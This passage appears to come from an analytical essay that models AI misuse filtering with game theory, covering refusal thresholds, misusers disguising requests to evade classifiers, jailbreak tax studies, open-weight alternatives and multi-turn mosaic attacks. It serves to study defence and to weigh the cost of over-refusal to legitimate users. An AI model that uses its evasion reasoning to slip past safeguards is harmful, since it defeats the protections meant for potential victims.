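In the middle range, an alarm is strong enough evidence to change his decision, and no equilibrium in fixed choices exists. If the defender made every machine look busy, the attacker would attack when there was no alarm and withdraw when there was one. If he judged idle machines the same way, trusting appearances unless there was an alarm, she could do better by leaving her honeypots idle. A honeypot that looks busy fools him only 10 per cent of the time, when the detector misses the disguise. An idle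 one fools him 30 per cent of the time, because a false alarm makes him disbelieve what he sees and attack. But if she always left her honeypots idle, he would learn to avoid idle machines. Both players therefore have to randomise. With 28 per cent honeypots, the defender makes 9 per cent of production systems look idle and leaves 47 per cent of honeypots idle. The attacker trusts appearances when there is no alarm and goes against them 83 per cent of the time when there is one. (These figures agree with the derivation in the paper's appendix. The formulas for the defender in its main text give different ones.)

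*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) compares this with a game that has no detector. In that game, the defender can make all the machines look alike in equilibrium, whatever the share of honeypots. So the detector creates the middle range, and a more accurate detector makes it wider.

Pawlick and colleagues measure a detector's quality by β − α and its bias towards raising alarms by β + α − 1. A detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 has the same quality as one with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, but the first is biased towards alarms and the second against them. If both kinds of correct guess are worth the same to the attacker, 75 per cent of messages in the middle range are honest with the first detector and 25 per cent with the second. A lie will probably go unnoticed when alarms are rare. When they are common, an honest message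 often sets off a false alarm, which helps the defender because the attacker then disbelieves the truth.

In their numerical experiments, a better detector never left the attacker worse off, and among detectors of the same quality, the attacker did best with one whose two error rates were equal. More surprisingly, a better detector sometimes also helped the defender. When 10 per cent of machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector attacks every machine, while one with a good detector acts on its alarms and withdraws from some machines, including production systems that the defender wants to protect.

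### What changes when the sender is a user

In the language-model version of this game, the user is the sender, the user's purpose is the type, and the provider is the receiver. The message is a claim, stated or implied, that the purpose is acceptable. This claim is false for misusers and true for legitimate users, so if everyone makes it, β is the filter's detection rate and α is its false-positive rate.

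The network game assumes that the defender wants the attacker to mistake production systems for honeypots and honeypots for production systems. This assumption clearly doesn't carry over to a provider and its users, because a tester doesn't want to be mistaken for a burglar, even though a burglar wants to be mistaken for a tester.

With this change, the game has a pure equilibrium even in the range where it had none before. Suppose all users claim a good purpose, and the provider uses the base rate and the filter to decide whom to answer. A user who admitted to a bad purpose would be refused, so no user gains by changing their claim. The provider has no reason to change its policy either, because that policy is already the best response to its beliefs. This pooling equilibrium exists at every base rate.

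The result about bias doesn't carry over either. A filter with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent is slightly biased against alarms. If half of all users were burglars and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, 91 per cent of testers in the original game would claim to be burglars. This model doesn't justify providers flagging more legitimate users to make people honest.

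The provider and the misuser can both affect the detector's accuracy. A provider trains its own filter and chooses the threshold, and a misuser can lower the detection rate with a better disguise. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, instead restate the model with the detector as a second move by nature, meaning that neither player controls its accuracy. The calculations that follow treat both rates as fixed, which is reasonable only until users adapt.

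### When to act on a flag

Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request is harmful, which is the share of all flagged requests that come from misusers:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the base rate is 0.1 per cent, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 requests, the counts are:

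| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

A flagged request is harmful with probability 90/1,089, or 8.3 per cent. This is 83 times the base rate, so the flag is strong evidence, but about eleven of every twelve flagged requests are legitimate. An unflagged request is harmful with probability of about 0.01 per cent.

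Whether an 8.3 per cent chance of misuse justifies a refusal depends on the payoffs. Let *B* be the benefit of serving a legitimate user and *L* the loss from serving a misuser, with refusals worth 0. Answering all the flagged requests yields 999*B* − 90*L*, which is positive if *L* is less than about 11 times *B*. Answering all the unflagged requests yields 98,901*B* − 10*L*, which is positive if *L* is less than about 9,900 times *B*.

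The provider therefore has three sensible policies. If the harm from serving a misuser is less than 11 times the benefit of serving a legitimate user, it should serve everyone, including the users its filter flags. Between 11 and about 9,900 times, it should refuse flagged requests and answer the rest. Above that, it should refuse everyone, because even unflagged requests are too dangerous.

In general, the provider should answer flagged requests if

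*L*/*B* < ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*d*)

and answer unflagged requests if

*L*/*B* < ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)).

The first factor is the number of legitimate requests per harmful one, and the second adjusts that ratio for the filter's result. Pawlick and colleagues derive equivalent conditions for an attacker who faces machines that all look alike, so this part of their analysis does apply here.

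Without a filter, the provider would answer everyone if *L* were below 999 times *B* and refuse everyone if it were higher. The filter's effect on users depends on which of these policies it replaces. If *L* is 100 times *B*, the filter denies answers to 999 legitimate users in order to stop 90 misusers, and the provider gains about 8,000*B* overall. If *L* is 5,000 times *B*, the filter lets the provider answer 98,901 legitimate users it would otherwise have refused. The provider then gains about 48,900*B* after subtracting the losses from the ten misusers who get through.

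Those ten misusers also benefit from the filter, because they would get nothing without it. This resembles the finding that a deceiver can gain from a better detector. A provider that judged its filter only by how many misusers it served would think the filter had made things worse.

### Rarer misusers and better disguises

The limits change when misusers become rarer or harder to detect. In this table, the false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent, and the last two columns give *L* as a multiple of *B*.

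| Base rate | Detection rate | Flagged requests that are harmful | Serve everyone below | Refuse everyone above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 8.3% | 11 | 9,890 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.9% | 111 | 98,990 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 4.8% | 20 | 1,978 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 19,798 |

If the base rate is a tenth as large, both limits are ten times higher. The filter now flags more legitimate users for every misuser, so the loss must be larger to justify refusing flagged users. The provider can also tolerate a larger loss before it has to refuse everyone. The upper limit is still 891 times the lower one, because this ratio depends only on the filter's two rates.

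Disguises that cut detection to 50 per cent raise the lower limit and reduce the upper one, which shrinks the ratio of the upper to the lower to 99. A flag is now weaker evidence of harm, and the absence of a flag is weaker evidence of a good purpose. If *L* is 15 times *B*, the provider should stop acting on flags and serve everyone. If *L* is 5,000 times *B*, it should stop answering anyone, and the 98,901 legitimate users who had been getting answers lose them because 100 misusers disguised their requests. Each misuser gains by disguising his own request, but in this second case, when they all do it, none of them gets an answer either.

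Providers don't know the base rate precisely, but they may not need to. If *L* is 300 times *B* and detection is 90 per cent, following the flag is the best policy for any base rate between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 31. At 50 per cent detection, the range is about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 150. So a provider that underestimates the number of hidden misusers by a factor of five could still choose the right policy, unless its estimate is close to one of the limits.

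Uncertainty about the loss can matter more, because the rule uses the average loss, and a small chance of disaster can account for most of it. Suppose the provider is 99 per cent sure that *L* is 300 times *B* but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 10 million times *B*. The average loss is then about 100,000 times *B*, which in the original example would change the best policy from following the flag to refusing everyone.

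### Why the same filter suits one subject and not another

Suppose a provider uses one filter for three subjects, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent in each. The base rates and losses are invented.

| Subject | Base rate | *L*/*B* | Follow the flag between | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Household chemical safety | 0.01% | 2 | 111 and 98,990 | Serve everyone |
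| Finding flaws in code | 1% | 50 | 1.1 and 980 | Follow the flag |
| Dangerous pathogens | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 111 and 98,990 | Refuse everyone |

The filter is useful only for the second subject, because for the other two the provider should do the same thing whether or not the filter flags a request.

The filter needs a different improvement for each of the two subjects where it fails. For household chemicals, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to below about 0.018 per cent before refusing flagged users was worthwhile. At 1 per cent, even a filter that caught every misuser would be useless. For pathogens, its detection rate would have to rise above about 99 per cent before the provider could safely answer anyone. Eliminating false positives would not help, because the filter would still miss too many misusers.

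Anthropic's guidance treats these two subjects similarly. It says Claude can probably tell users which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, because the information is freely available and useful for safety. A misuser gains little from the answer, which makes *L* small. But the guidance says Claude should refuse content that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, even if the user is probably doing legitimate work such as vaccine research.

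The guidance also tells Claude that it isn't the only safeguard and doesn't need to act as the last line of defence. In the model, a second safeguard reduces the loss from answering. If it independently stopped 90 per cent of the remaining harm, *L* would fall from 1,000,000 to 100,000 times *B* in the pathogen example. That is just above the limit of 98,990, so the provider should still refuse everyone.

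Requests within a subject can differ just as much. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests about making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a type of network device. Three standard ways of classifying attacks put both requests in the same category. The study's experts rated the Windows request as quite common among legitimate users and low in risk, and the other as quite uncommon, medium in risk and much more technically demanding. A provider that used one base rate and one loss for all of computer security would miss these differences.

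Linder and colleagues suggest that the ratio of harmful to legitimate requests may matter more than the number of legitimate requests. This fits Bayes' rule, under which a request is evidence of misuse only if misusers make it more often than legitimate users do, however rare or common it is. Even a common request may therefore deserve caution. But the ratio is hard to estimate. Linder and colleagues found that experts' ratings of how often legitimate users make a request were highly subjective, and they recommend using data on real requests instead.

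The filter's error rates can also vary by subject, since legitimate security work looks more like an attack than most requests do. In the defenders' competition, the refusal rate for prompts with words such as "exploit" was 30.5 per cent. If the filter flagged that share of testers in the example about code, the lower limit would rise from 1.1 to about 34. With *L* at 50 times *B*, following the flag would still be the best policy, even though it would deny answers to almost a third of testers. The provider could raise its threshold to refuse fewer testers, but the number of burglars this let through would depend on how they changed their requests in response.

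## Setting the refusal threshold when misusers adapt

Misusers can change their requests to get below a filter's threshold, and researchers have studied this in two kinds of game. In adversarial classification, an adversary alters the filter's input, and the filter's designer tries to anticipate the changes. In strategic classification, everyone subject to the filter can alter their input, including people with good intentions. In both games, altering the input has drawbacks, such as the effort it takes, and people do it only when the gain outweighs them.

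In a simple version of the problem, tightening the filter makes it refuse ten times as many legitimate users without stopping any more misusers. Tightening works better if disguises are limited or have serious drawbacks for misusers, but recent measurements suggest that the best disguises have only very small drawbacks. A stricter filter may also send misusers to another system long before disguise stops being worthwhile.

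### Spam filters that expect a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a contest between a spammer and an email filter. The filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary email, and it blocks a message if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the changes that get his message through with the least loss to him, and he makes them only if that loss is smaller than the message's worth to him. He wouldn't, for example, change an advertisement so much that it no longer sold the product.

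In one experiment, a spammer gained 20 units of utility for each message delivered and lost 1 for each word he added. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before he adapted and all 481 afterwards. The researchers built another filter that accounted for his adaptation. For each message, it identified the spam messages he would have changed into that one and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 of the 481.

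It also blocked none of 2,412 legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. Spammers now disguised almost all their spam, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be legitimate.

These results depend on the information available to each side. The new filter was designed using the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer assumed that he still faced the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The spammer stopped using words that the filter had learned to associate with spam, the filter then lost that association, and he started using the words again.

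### A threshold that burglars can follow

Suppose legitimate requests to a language model have an average risk score of 0, and undisguised harmful ones have an average of 3. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds are within one point of the group's average. An answer is worth 10 to a burglar. He can lower his average score as much as he likes, with each point taking effort equivalent to 2 on the same scale, but he can't predict any request's exact score.

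With a threshold of *t* and *n* points of disguise, he succeeds with probability Φ(*t* − 3 + *n*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. His net gain is

10 × Φ(*t* − 3 + *n*) − 2*n*.

The misuser adds disguise until the loss from adding a little more would equal the gain. With these numbers, he stops when his average score is 1.175 points below the threshold, which gives him an 88 per cent chance of success. If the provider lowers the threshold by one point, he adds one more point of disguise, which reduces his net gain by 2, but he still succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

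| Threshold | False-positive rate | Success without disguise | Best disguise, in points | Success with best disguise | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 1.8 | 88% | 5.1 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 4% | 2.9 | 88% | 3.0 |
| −0.22 | 59% | 0.1% | 4.4 | 88% | 0.0 |

A provider that tested its filter on undisguised requests would think that tightening the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 raised the detection rate from 75 to 96 per cent. The real rate against these burglars is 12 per cent at both thresholds, so a flag is also much weaker evidence of misuse than the provider would think. The stricter threshold refuses ten times as many testers and only makes the burglars work harder.

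Once the false-positive rate reaches about 59 per cent, a burglar does no better by disguising his request than by sending it plainly, and a plain request almost never succeeds.

Every threshold between about 4.18 and −0.22 lets through the same share of burglars, so the best of these is the loosest, which refuses only one or two legitimate requests in 100,000. To let through a smaller share of burglars, the provider has to set the threshold below about −0.22 and refuse more than half of all testers. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this stricter policy is worthwhile only if the loss from serving a misuser is more than about 670 times the benefit of serving a legitimate user.

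### When a stricter threshold does stop misusers

The constant success rate follows from the assumptions that burglars all value an answer equally, know the threshold, and can add any amount of disguise, with each point taking the same effort. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, provided that a disguise lowers all the scores by the same amount.

Suppose instead that a disguise can remove at most two points, because a request for a working attack will always look somewhat like one. The burglar can still remove the 1.8 points he needs to at the looser threshold, but not the 2.9 he needs to at the stricter one, so tightening the threshold cuts his success rate from 88 to 61 per cent. The effect is similar but smaller if each further point takes more effort to remove than the last. If removing *n* points takes *n*²/2 units of effort instead of 2*n*, tightening the threshold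 cuts his success rate from 89 to 82 per cent.

Misusers also differ in how much they want the answer. One who values it at 6 instead of 10 uses a disguise at the looser threshold and succeeds 73 per cent of the time. At the stricter threshold, a disguise isn't worth the effort to him, so he sends a plain request, which succeeds only 4 per cent of the time. Tightening the filter could therefore stop many casual misusers while leaving the success rate of determined ones unchanged. If the determined ones do most of the harm, the number of blocked requests will be a poor measure of how much harm the provider has prevented.

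Keeping the threshold secret helps little in this example. If the provider chose between 2.33 and 1.28 at random for each request, the burglar's best disguise would still succeed 86 per cent of the time, because the thresholds are close enough that a little extra disguise works against both.

Randomising matters more when neither side commits to a policy first. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticise the spam study for letting each side adapt only once. In their game, an attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards. He keeps the reward even if he is caught, but then he also incurs a penalty. If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would choose the most rewarding attack that it missed. The defender would then do better with a slightly lower threshold, and the attacker would adjust again.

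In equilibrium, the defender randomises among thresholds so that more rewarding attacks are more likely to be detected. If the penalty for getting caught is 10, an attack worth 8 must be 20 percentage points more likely to be caught than one worth 6, or the attacker would prefer one to the other. The attacker mostly imitates normal behaviour, but only the forms of it that bring the highest rewards. For a language model, this suggests that the filter should be strictest about the answers misusers value most, even if other requests look more suspicious.

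### When legitimate users adapt too

So far only the burglar has changed his request, but a tester who keeps getting refused will reword hers too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone respond this way. Its introductory example is a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn the rule can fill an attic with unread books to get their children admitted.

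This is a Stackelberg game because the designer publishes a rule first, anticipating how people will then change their features at a known cost. Nobody makes a change that costs more than acceptance is worth. The designer wants the rule to judge people by their original features.

Their solution is to set a stricter threshold than the designer really wants. In the language-model example, suppose now that all users know their exact scores, value an answer at 10 and pay 2 per point to lower their scores. They will then lower their scores by up to five points to get an answer. If the provider wants to serve users whose original score is below 2.33, it should set the threshold five points lower, at −2.67. Those users will lower their scores enough to be served, and everyone else would have to pay more than the answer is worth to them. The filter then stops 75 per cent of burglars and 1 per cent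 of testers, as it would if nobody adapted.

But the average tester who gets an answer loses 5.3 by changing her request, more than half of what the answer is worth to her. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of loss a social burden and examines how it and the institution's own payoff change as the threshold becomes stricter. The provider's error rates don't include this burden, because a tester who spends an hour rewording a legitimate request still counts as a success if she eventually gets an answer.

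If testers didn't adapt, the same threshold would refuse 99.6 per cent of them. The remedy therefore works only if legitimate users know the rule, can meet it more easily than misusers can, and think the answer is worth the effort. A persistent burglar may learn the rule quite well, but an occasional user who gives up after one refusal meets none of these conditions.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method did better than a standard classifier even when users adapted only a little and the estimate of how hard it was for them to adapt was partly wrong. They warn against relying on secrecy, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions they see.

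The best rule is easy to calculate when the effort of changing a score depends only on how far it has to move. When effort can vary in any way, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, no fast method can always find even a rule that no small adjustment would improve. A provider will probably have to adjust its filter by trial and error, and misusers will respond to each adjustment.

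### Hiding that a machine wrote the text

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) applies the same idea to writers who use language models and face a detector of AI-written text. These users are hiding who wrote the text, and most have no harmful purpose. The model is useful here because the detector, like a refusal policy, rejects anything that scores above a threshold, and users can put in effort to score below it.

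Each writer chooses how much of the work to give to the language model and how much to edit the result. The detector measures one feature, such as the frequency of certain words, and a writer whose text scores too high on it faces a penalty. Readers care about other features too, including the quality of the argument.

Detection never increases the feature that the detector measures, but it can increase the use of language models. Suppose a writer's own prose contains some of the words that a detector treats as suspicious. Without a detector, she writes the text herself, because the model would use those words even more often and make the text worse. With a detector, she has to edit them out whoever writes the draft, so she may as well let the model write it and benefit from its better arguments. Some writers switch to the model in this way no matter how severe the penalty is. If editing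 is impossible, detection can't increase model use, because using the model less is the only way to avoid being detected.

A detector can also make the writing worse. If editing takes a lot of effort, a writer may use the model less and lose good arguments that the detector wasn't measuring.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that many stylistic words became much more common in the abstracts of computer science papers after 2022 and then declined. Writers may have dropped the words to avoid detection, but the researchers point out that newer models may use them less.

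The same thing can mislead a provider that tracks its risk scores. In the threshold example, the average harmful request scores 3 without disguise, about 1.2 at the looser threshold and 0.1 at the stricter one. The provider would conclude that its traffic had become almost entirely harmless, although 88 per cent of burglars were still getting answers. In both the example and the model of writers, users know exactly where the threshold is, which exaggerates how precisely real users can respond.

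### How much usefulness a disguise costs

A burglar who disguises his request to a language model may have to put in more effort or accept a less useful answer, and the difference matters to his victim. If the disguise only takes effort, a successful attempt gets him everything he wanted. Hardt and colleagues give an example of the other kind of disguise, in which a spammer removes a link to malicious software from his message. The message may then get past the filter, but it no longer serves his purpose.

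Suppose disguise takes no effort, but each point of it reduces the value of the burglar's answer by 2. He now uses a little less disguise and succeeds 83 per cent of the time at the looser threshold and 77 per cent at the stricter one. Tightening the filter therefore stops few additional attempts, but it reduces the average value of what he gets, counting failures as 0, by about 30 per cent, from 5.6 to 3.9.

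Whether this happens in practice depends on how much less useful a model's answers are when the request is disguised. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss for several known jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model past its safeguards. Answers to harmful questions are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology. They then used the jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether the answers were correct.

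The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds. If a model usually answers 90 per cent of questions correctly but only 45 per cent after a jailbreak, the tax is 50 per cent. Refusals don't count towards it, so a method that rarely succeeds can still have a low tax.

The tax was as high as 92 per cent for some methods on school mathematics, and close to zero for others. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the tax and a method's success rate, and larger versions of the same model were no better at preserving accuracy.

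A misuser won't choose a method at random, so the average tax overestimates his loss. If he can find one method that evades the filter and preserves the answer, the tax on the others hardly matters to him.

Newer models also seem to lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreak methods on five Anthropic models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal performance. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7 per cent with maximum thinking time.

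This seems to contradict the earlier finding about larger models, but the two studies used different models and methods. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to understand a heavily disguised question, while a stronger model could understand and answer it. The models in the earlier study may all have been too weak to show this difference.

In the threshold example, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the burglar loses 3.7, or 37 per cent of the answer's value, by using the best disguise. That is close to the average loss for Haiku but nearly five times the loss for Opus. The most effective method in the newer study got past Anthropic's classifiers in almost every test and reduced the performance of Opus by only about 2 per cent. Versions of this method that evaded the classifier better didn't produce worse answers.

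A provider can't rely on a stricter threshold if extra disguise barely reduces the misuser's gain. If each point of disguise reduced the burglar's gain by 0.2 instead of 2, he would succeed 99 per cent of the time at both thresholds, with a net gain above 9. No threshold that still served testers would make him give up disguising. This calculation leaves out the money and time needed to find such an effective disguise, which may be a bigger barrier than any loss in the answer.

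Losses may still be substantial on some tasks. In the newer study, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus trained without refusals had to carry out a task, and the average loss was 40 per cent. A burglar who wants the model to conduct a long break-in may therefore lose more than one who wants a single fact, since one mistake can spoil the later steps. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) found that, for several models, answers tended to serve the hidden request less well as concealment increased.

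Anthropic's researchers conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less useful. They tested only one company's models and used questions that stand in for harmful ones, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the conclusion is more credible because it goes against the company's interest in showing that its safeguards work.

### When misusers leave for another system

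A burglar may move to another system long before disguise stops being worthwhile. Game theorists call his best alternative the outside option. In the original example, his net gain when he uses a disguise is 0.45 + 2*t*, where *t* is the threshold. If another system offers a net gain of 4, he leaves when the threshold falls below about 1.78, where the false-positive rate is 3.8 per cent.

| Net gain from another system | False-positive rate at which misusers leave |
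|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.01% |

When burglars can switch to a good alternative system, even a mild filter can seem to cut successful misuse from 88 per cent to zero, which distorts the provider's incentives. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing 3.8 per cent of testers to drive the burglars away is worthwhile for the provider when the loss from serving a misuser is more than about 43 times the benefit of serving a legitimate user. Without the alternative, the figure was 670. But if the other system is just as useful for burglary, the stricter filter refuses testers without protecting victims, and misuse falls only in the provider's own records.

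Open-weight models are an important outside option for misusers. Their developers publish the parameters, so a misuser can run one on his own computers without a provider filtering his requests. He still has to pay for the computing, and the model may be less capable than the best closed ones. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is a useful measure of how long a closed model's refusals can keep a capability from him.

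Suppose the lag is six months, and a closed model first becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw in January. Until July, a burglar who needs such a flaw has no good substitute, so his outside option may be close to 0. After that, he can get the full value of 10 from an open-weight model without any disguise. If the effort of running it reduces his gain by 1, he still nets 9, compared with 8.8 from the closed model at the loosest threshold in the example.

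The lag also varies by task. Less capable models could also find the flaws described in the Fable 5 report, so misusers already had a good outside option for that task. A provider could therefore keep a strict filter for what only its own model can do and loosen it as substitutes appear, since refusals would then prevent much less harm but still burden testers.

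## Harmless requests that add up to harm

So far the provider has judged each request by itself. A misuser can get around that with a mosaic, a set of requests that are each harmless but whose answers can be combined to do harm. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game with many turns and proves that a provider can't stop every mosaic and still be useful unless it remembers what a user has asked. But memory helps only if misusers and legitimate users ask for different combinations of things, and a burglar and a security tester may ask for the same ones.

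The game also matters for training because some developers now improve a model's safeguards by having another model attack it. If usefulness isn't scored, the defending model can win by refusing everything.

### A conversation with a hidden purpose

A conversation in this game lasts a fixed number of turns. In each turn, the user sends a prompt and the provider answers or refuses. The user's type is again his purpose, which the provider never observes. The game has no base rate of misuse. The provider must prevent harm whatever a misuser does, and its usefulness is the value it provides to the legitimate user it serves worst. This standard is much stricter than the average payoffs used earlier.

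The game has two tests for harm. LocalBad looks at one prompt and its response, and Fail looks at the whole transcript. Each equals 1 if it finds harm and 0 if not. With *x*(*t*) for the prompt at turn *t*, *y*(*t*) for the response and τ for the transcript, a mosaic is a conversation in which

LocalBad(*x*(*t*), *y*(*t*)) = 0 for every *t*, but Fail(τ) = 1.

Suppose A, B and C are three requests. The answers to A and B together make a burglary possible, but neither answer alone is any use to a burglar. The answers to C and B together are useful only for repairs. A burglar sends A and then B, while a tester sends C and then B. Even a filter with unlimited capacity would pass all three requests if it judged them one at a time, because none of them is harmful on its own.

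La Malfa and colleagues compare providers by what they can see. One sees only the current prompt, another sees the full history, and a third, which the paper calls a "watchman", sees the current prompt and a running summary. After each turn, the watchman updates its summary using the latest response and the next prompt. It can't reread anything it left out.

### Why a short memory isn't enough

A provider without memory sees only B at the second turn, so it must answer B with the same probability, *p*, whether the burglar or the tester sent it. The burglar completes his mosaic with probability *p*, so preventing all harm requires *p* = 0, which means the tester never gets her answer.

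The theorem covers cases where answering B completes the harm once the user has sent A, regardless of how the provider responded to A. If the burglar needs both answers from this provider, the provider could refuse A instead. But without memory it would have to refuse A to everyone, so legitimate users who need A would be refused instead of those who need B.

A provider that can accept some harm can instead weigh the base rate against its losses and benefits, as it would for a single request. The impossibility result matters most for subjects where even one successful misuse would be a disaster.

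Remembering only the most recent prompts doesn't let the provider reliably tell the burglar from the tester. Suppose the provider remembers 50 prompts and a conversation lasts 51 turns. The burglar starts with A and the tester starts with C, then both send the same 49 harmless prompts and finish with B. When B arrives, the first prompt has dropped out of the provider's memory, so the two users look identical again. The same argument works for any memory shorter than the conversation.

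The window in this proof contains only the user's prompts. If it also contained the provider's responses, the provider could store information about earlier prompts in them, which would extend its memory. A language model that rereads the whole conversation also avoids the problem, until the conversation gets too long for it or the user starts a new one.

### When a running summary is enough

At each turn, the watchman has to determine whether an answer now could lead to harm even if the provider refused everything afterwards. If it could, the request is unsafe to answer. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a provider with a watchman can prevent all harm and still help legitimate users under four conditions:

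- The summary always distinguishes histories in which the current request is safe to answer from those in which it is unsafe.
- A conversation in which the provider refuses everything never causes harm.
- Every request that a legitimate user needs answered is safe to answer at that point.
- When legitimate users send the same prompt and have the same summary, one answer can help all of them.

The provider then refuses unsafe requests and answers the others. This prevents harm because the last request it answers in any conversation is safe, meaning that no harm can follow if the provider refuses everything afterwards, which it does. If the provider never answers a request, the second condition rules out harm. The other two conditions ensure that legitimate users get useful answers.

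The third condition is the hardest to meet. A tester may need answers to both A and B for the same reason an attacker does, to learn whether a program's flaws can be combined to break in. B is then useful to the tester but unsafe to answer, and even a perfect record of the conversation doesn't show whether the tester or the attacker is asking. The provider has to go back to comparing base rates and losses, or get evidence from outside the conversation.

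A longer memory can make this worse. A tester who uses the model every day for a year may well ask for A for one client and B for another, and a monitor that keeps a record of every request would then treat her as a risk. In the game that La Malfa and colleagues use to measure the effect of memory, every answer counts as harmful once all the pieces have appeared, so she would get no more answers for the rest of the game.

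### What the summary has to store

Suppose a mosaic has *m* pieces, which may arrive in any order. The watchman must record exactly which ones have arrived. If it kept the same summary for two different sets of pieces, the user could send whatever was missing from one set. That would complete the mosaic in one case but not the other, and the watchman couldn't distinguish the two cases. It therefore needs a different summary, or state, for each of the 2^*m* possible sets.

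Although the number of states grows exponentially with the number of pieces, the watchman needs only one bit of memory per piece to record any one state. With 30 pieces there are about a billion states, and the watchman can record any of them by ticking boxes on a list of 30.

Recognising a harmful combination may be harder than remembering its parts. Suppose the watchman has stored 20 items and can ask a perfect judge whether any chosen set of them, together with the new prompt, is harmful. If the verdict on one set reveals nothing about the others, the watchman may have to ask about all 1,048,576 sets. Even an algorithm that chooses sets at random and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time needs about 350,000 questions on average in the worst case.

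But in most misuse, adding information never seems to make a harmful set harmless, since a burglar who learns an extra fact can ignore it. When this holds, the watchman can ask a judge about all 20 items at once. In practice, no judge is perfect, and a real one may overlook two important items among hundreds.

### Learning which combinations are harmful

A watchman may still be easy to train despite both of these results. Suppose there are 100 known pieces, and some unknown group of them is harmful whenever all its members appear together. A learner can keep only the pieces that appear in every history labelled harmful. About 7,200 labelled histories are enough for 99 per cent accuracy on similar histories, with 95 per cent confidence. The learner never flags a safe history, because it always keeps every piece in the harmful group.

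A watchman that is accurate on typical histories can still be unsafe, because a misuser can look for a rare history that it gets wrong and send that one every time.

Guaranteeing that a watchman will catch the harmful combination can require much more evidence. Suppose four of the 100 pieces form the mosaic and each labelled history contains at most ten pieces. There are about 3.9 million possible four-piece combinations, so after 1,000 histories the learner may well have seen no harmful example. According to the bound in *Reflections and Fragments*, a watchman that catches the mosaic at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever combination it is, must wrongly flag, on average, at least 84 per cent of all four-piece combinations. The result depends on the ten-piece limit. If the learner could test histories containing 99 of the 100 pieces, it could identify the mosaic with 100 tests, each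 leaving out a different piece.

### How errors build up over a conversation

A real watchman will sometimes miss an unsafe request. If it does so with probability at most δ, the chance of harm over *N* turns is at most *N*δ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, up to 20 per cent of 20-turn conversations could lead to harm. This bound is close to the true figure for a misuser who can send an unsafe request at every turn. If the misses are independent, at least one occurs in 18 per cent of such conversations (1 − 0.99^20). To keep the bound at 1 per cent over 20 turns, the provider needs a miss rate of 0.05 per cent.

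The miss rate in the bound is the watchman's chance of missing the unsafe history it is most likely to miss. An ordinary test would instead give a provider the average over the histories sampled. A watchman that always missed the same 1 per cent of unsafe histories and caught the rest would have a miss rate of 1 per cent on a test that sampled them evenly. Its miss rate in the bound would be 100 per cent, because a misuser who found one of those histories would succeed every time.

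False positives add up differently. If each answer is useful by itself, a watchman that wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe requests is still at least 95 per cent as useful as a perfect one. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that miss rates must be very low in long conversations, even if that means more unnecessary refusals. But if a tester needs all 20 answers to finish a job, she has only a 36 per cent chance of getting them at a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

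### Several accounts and several providers

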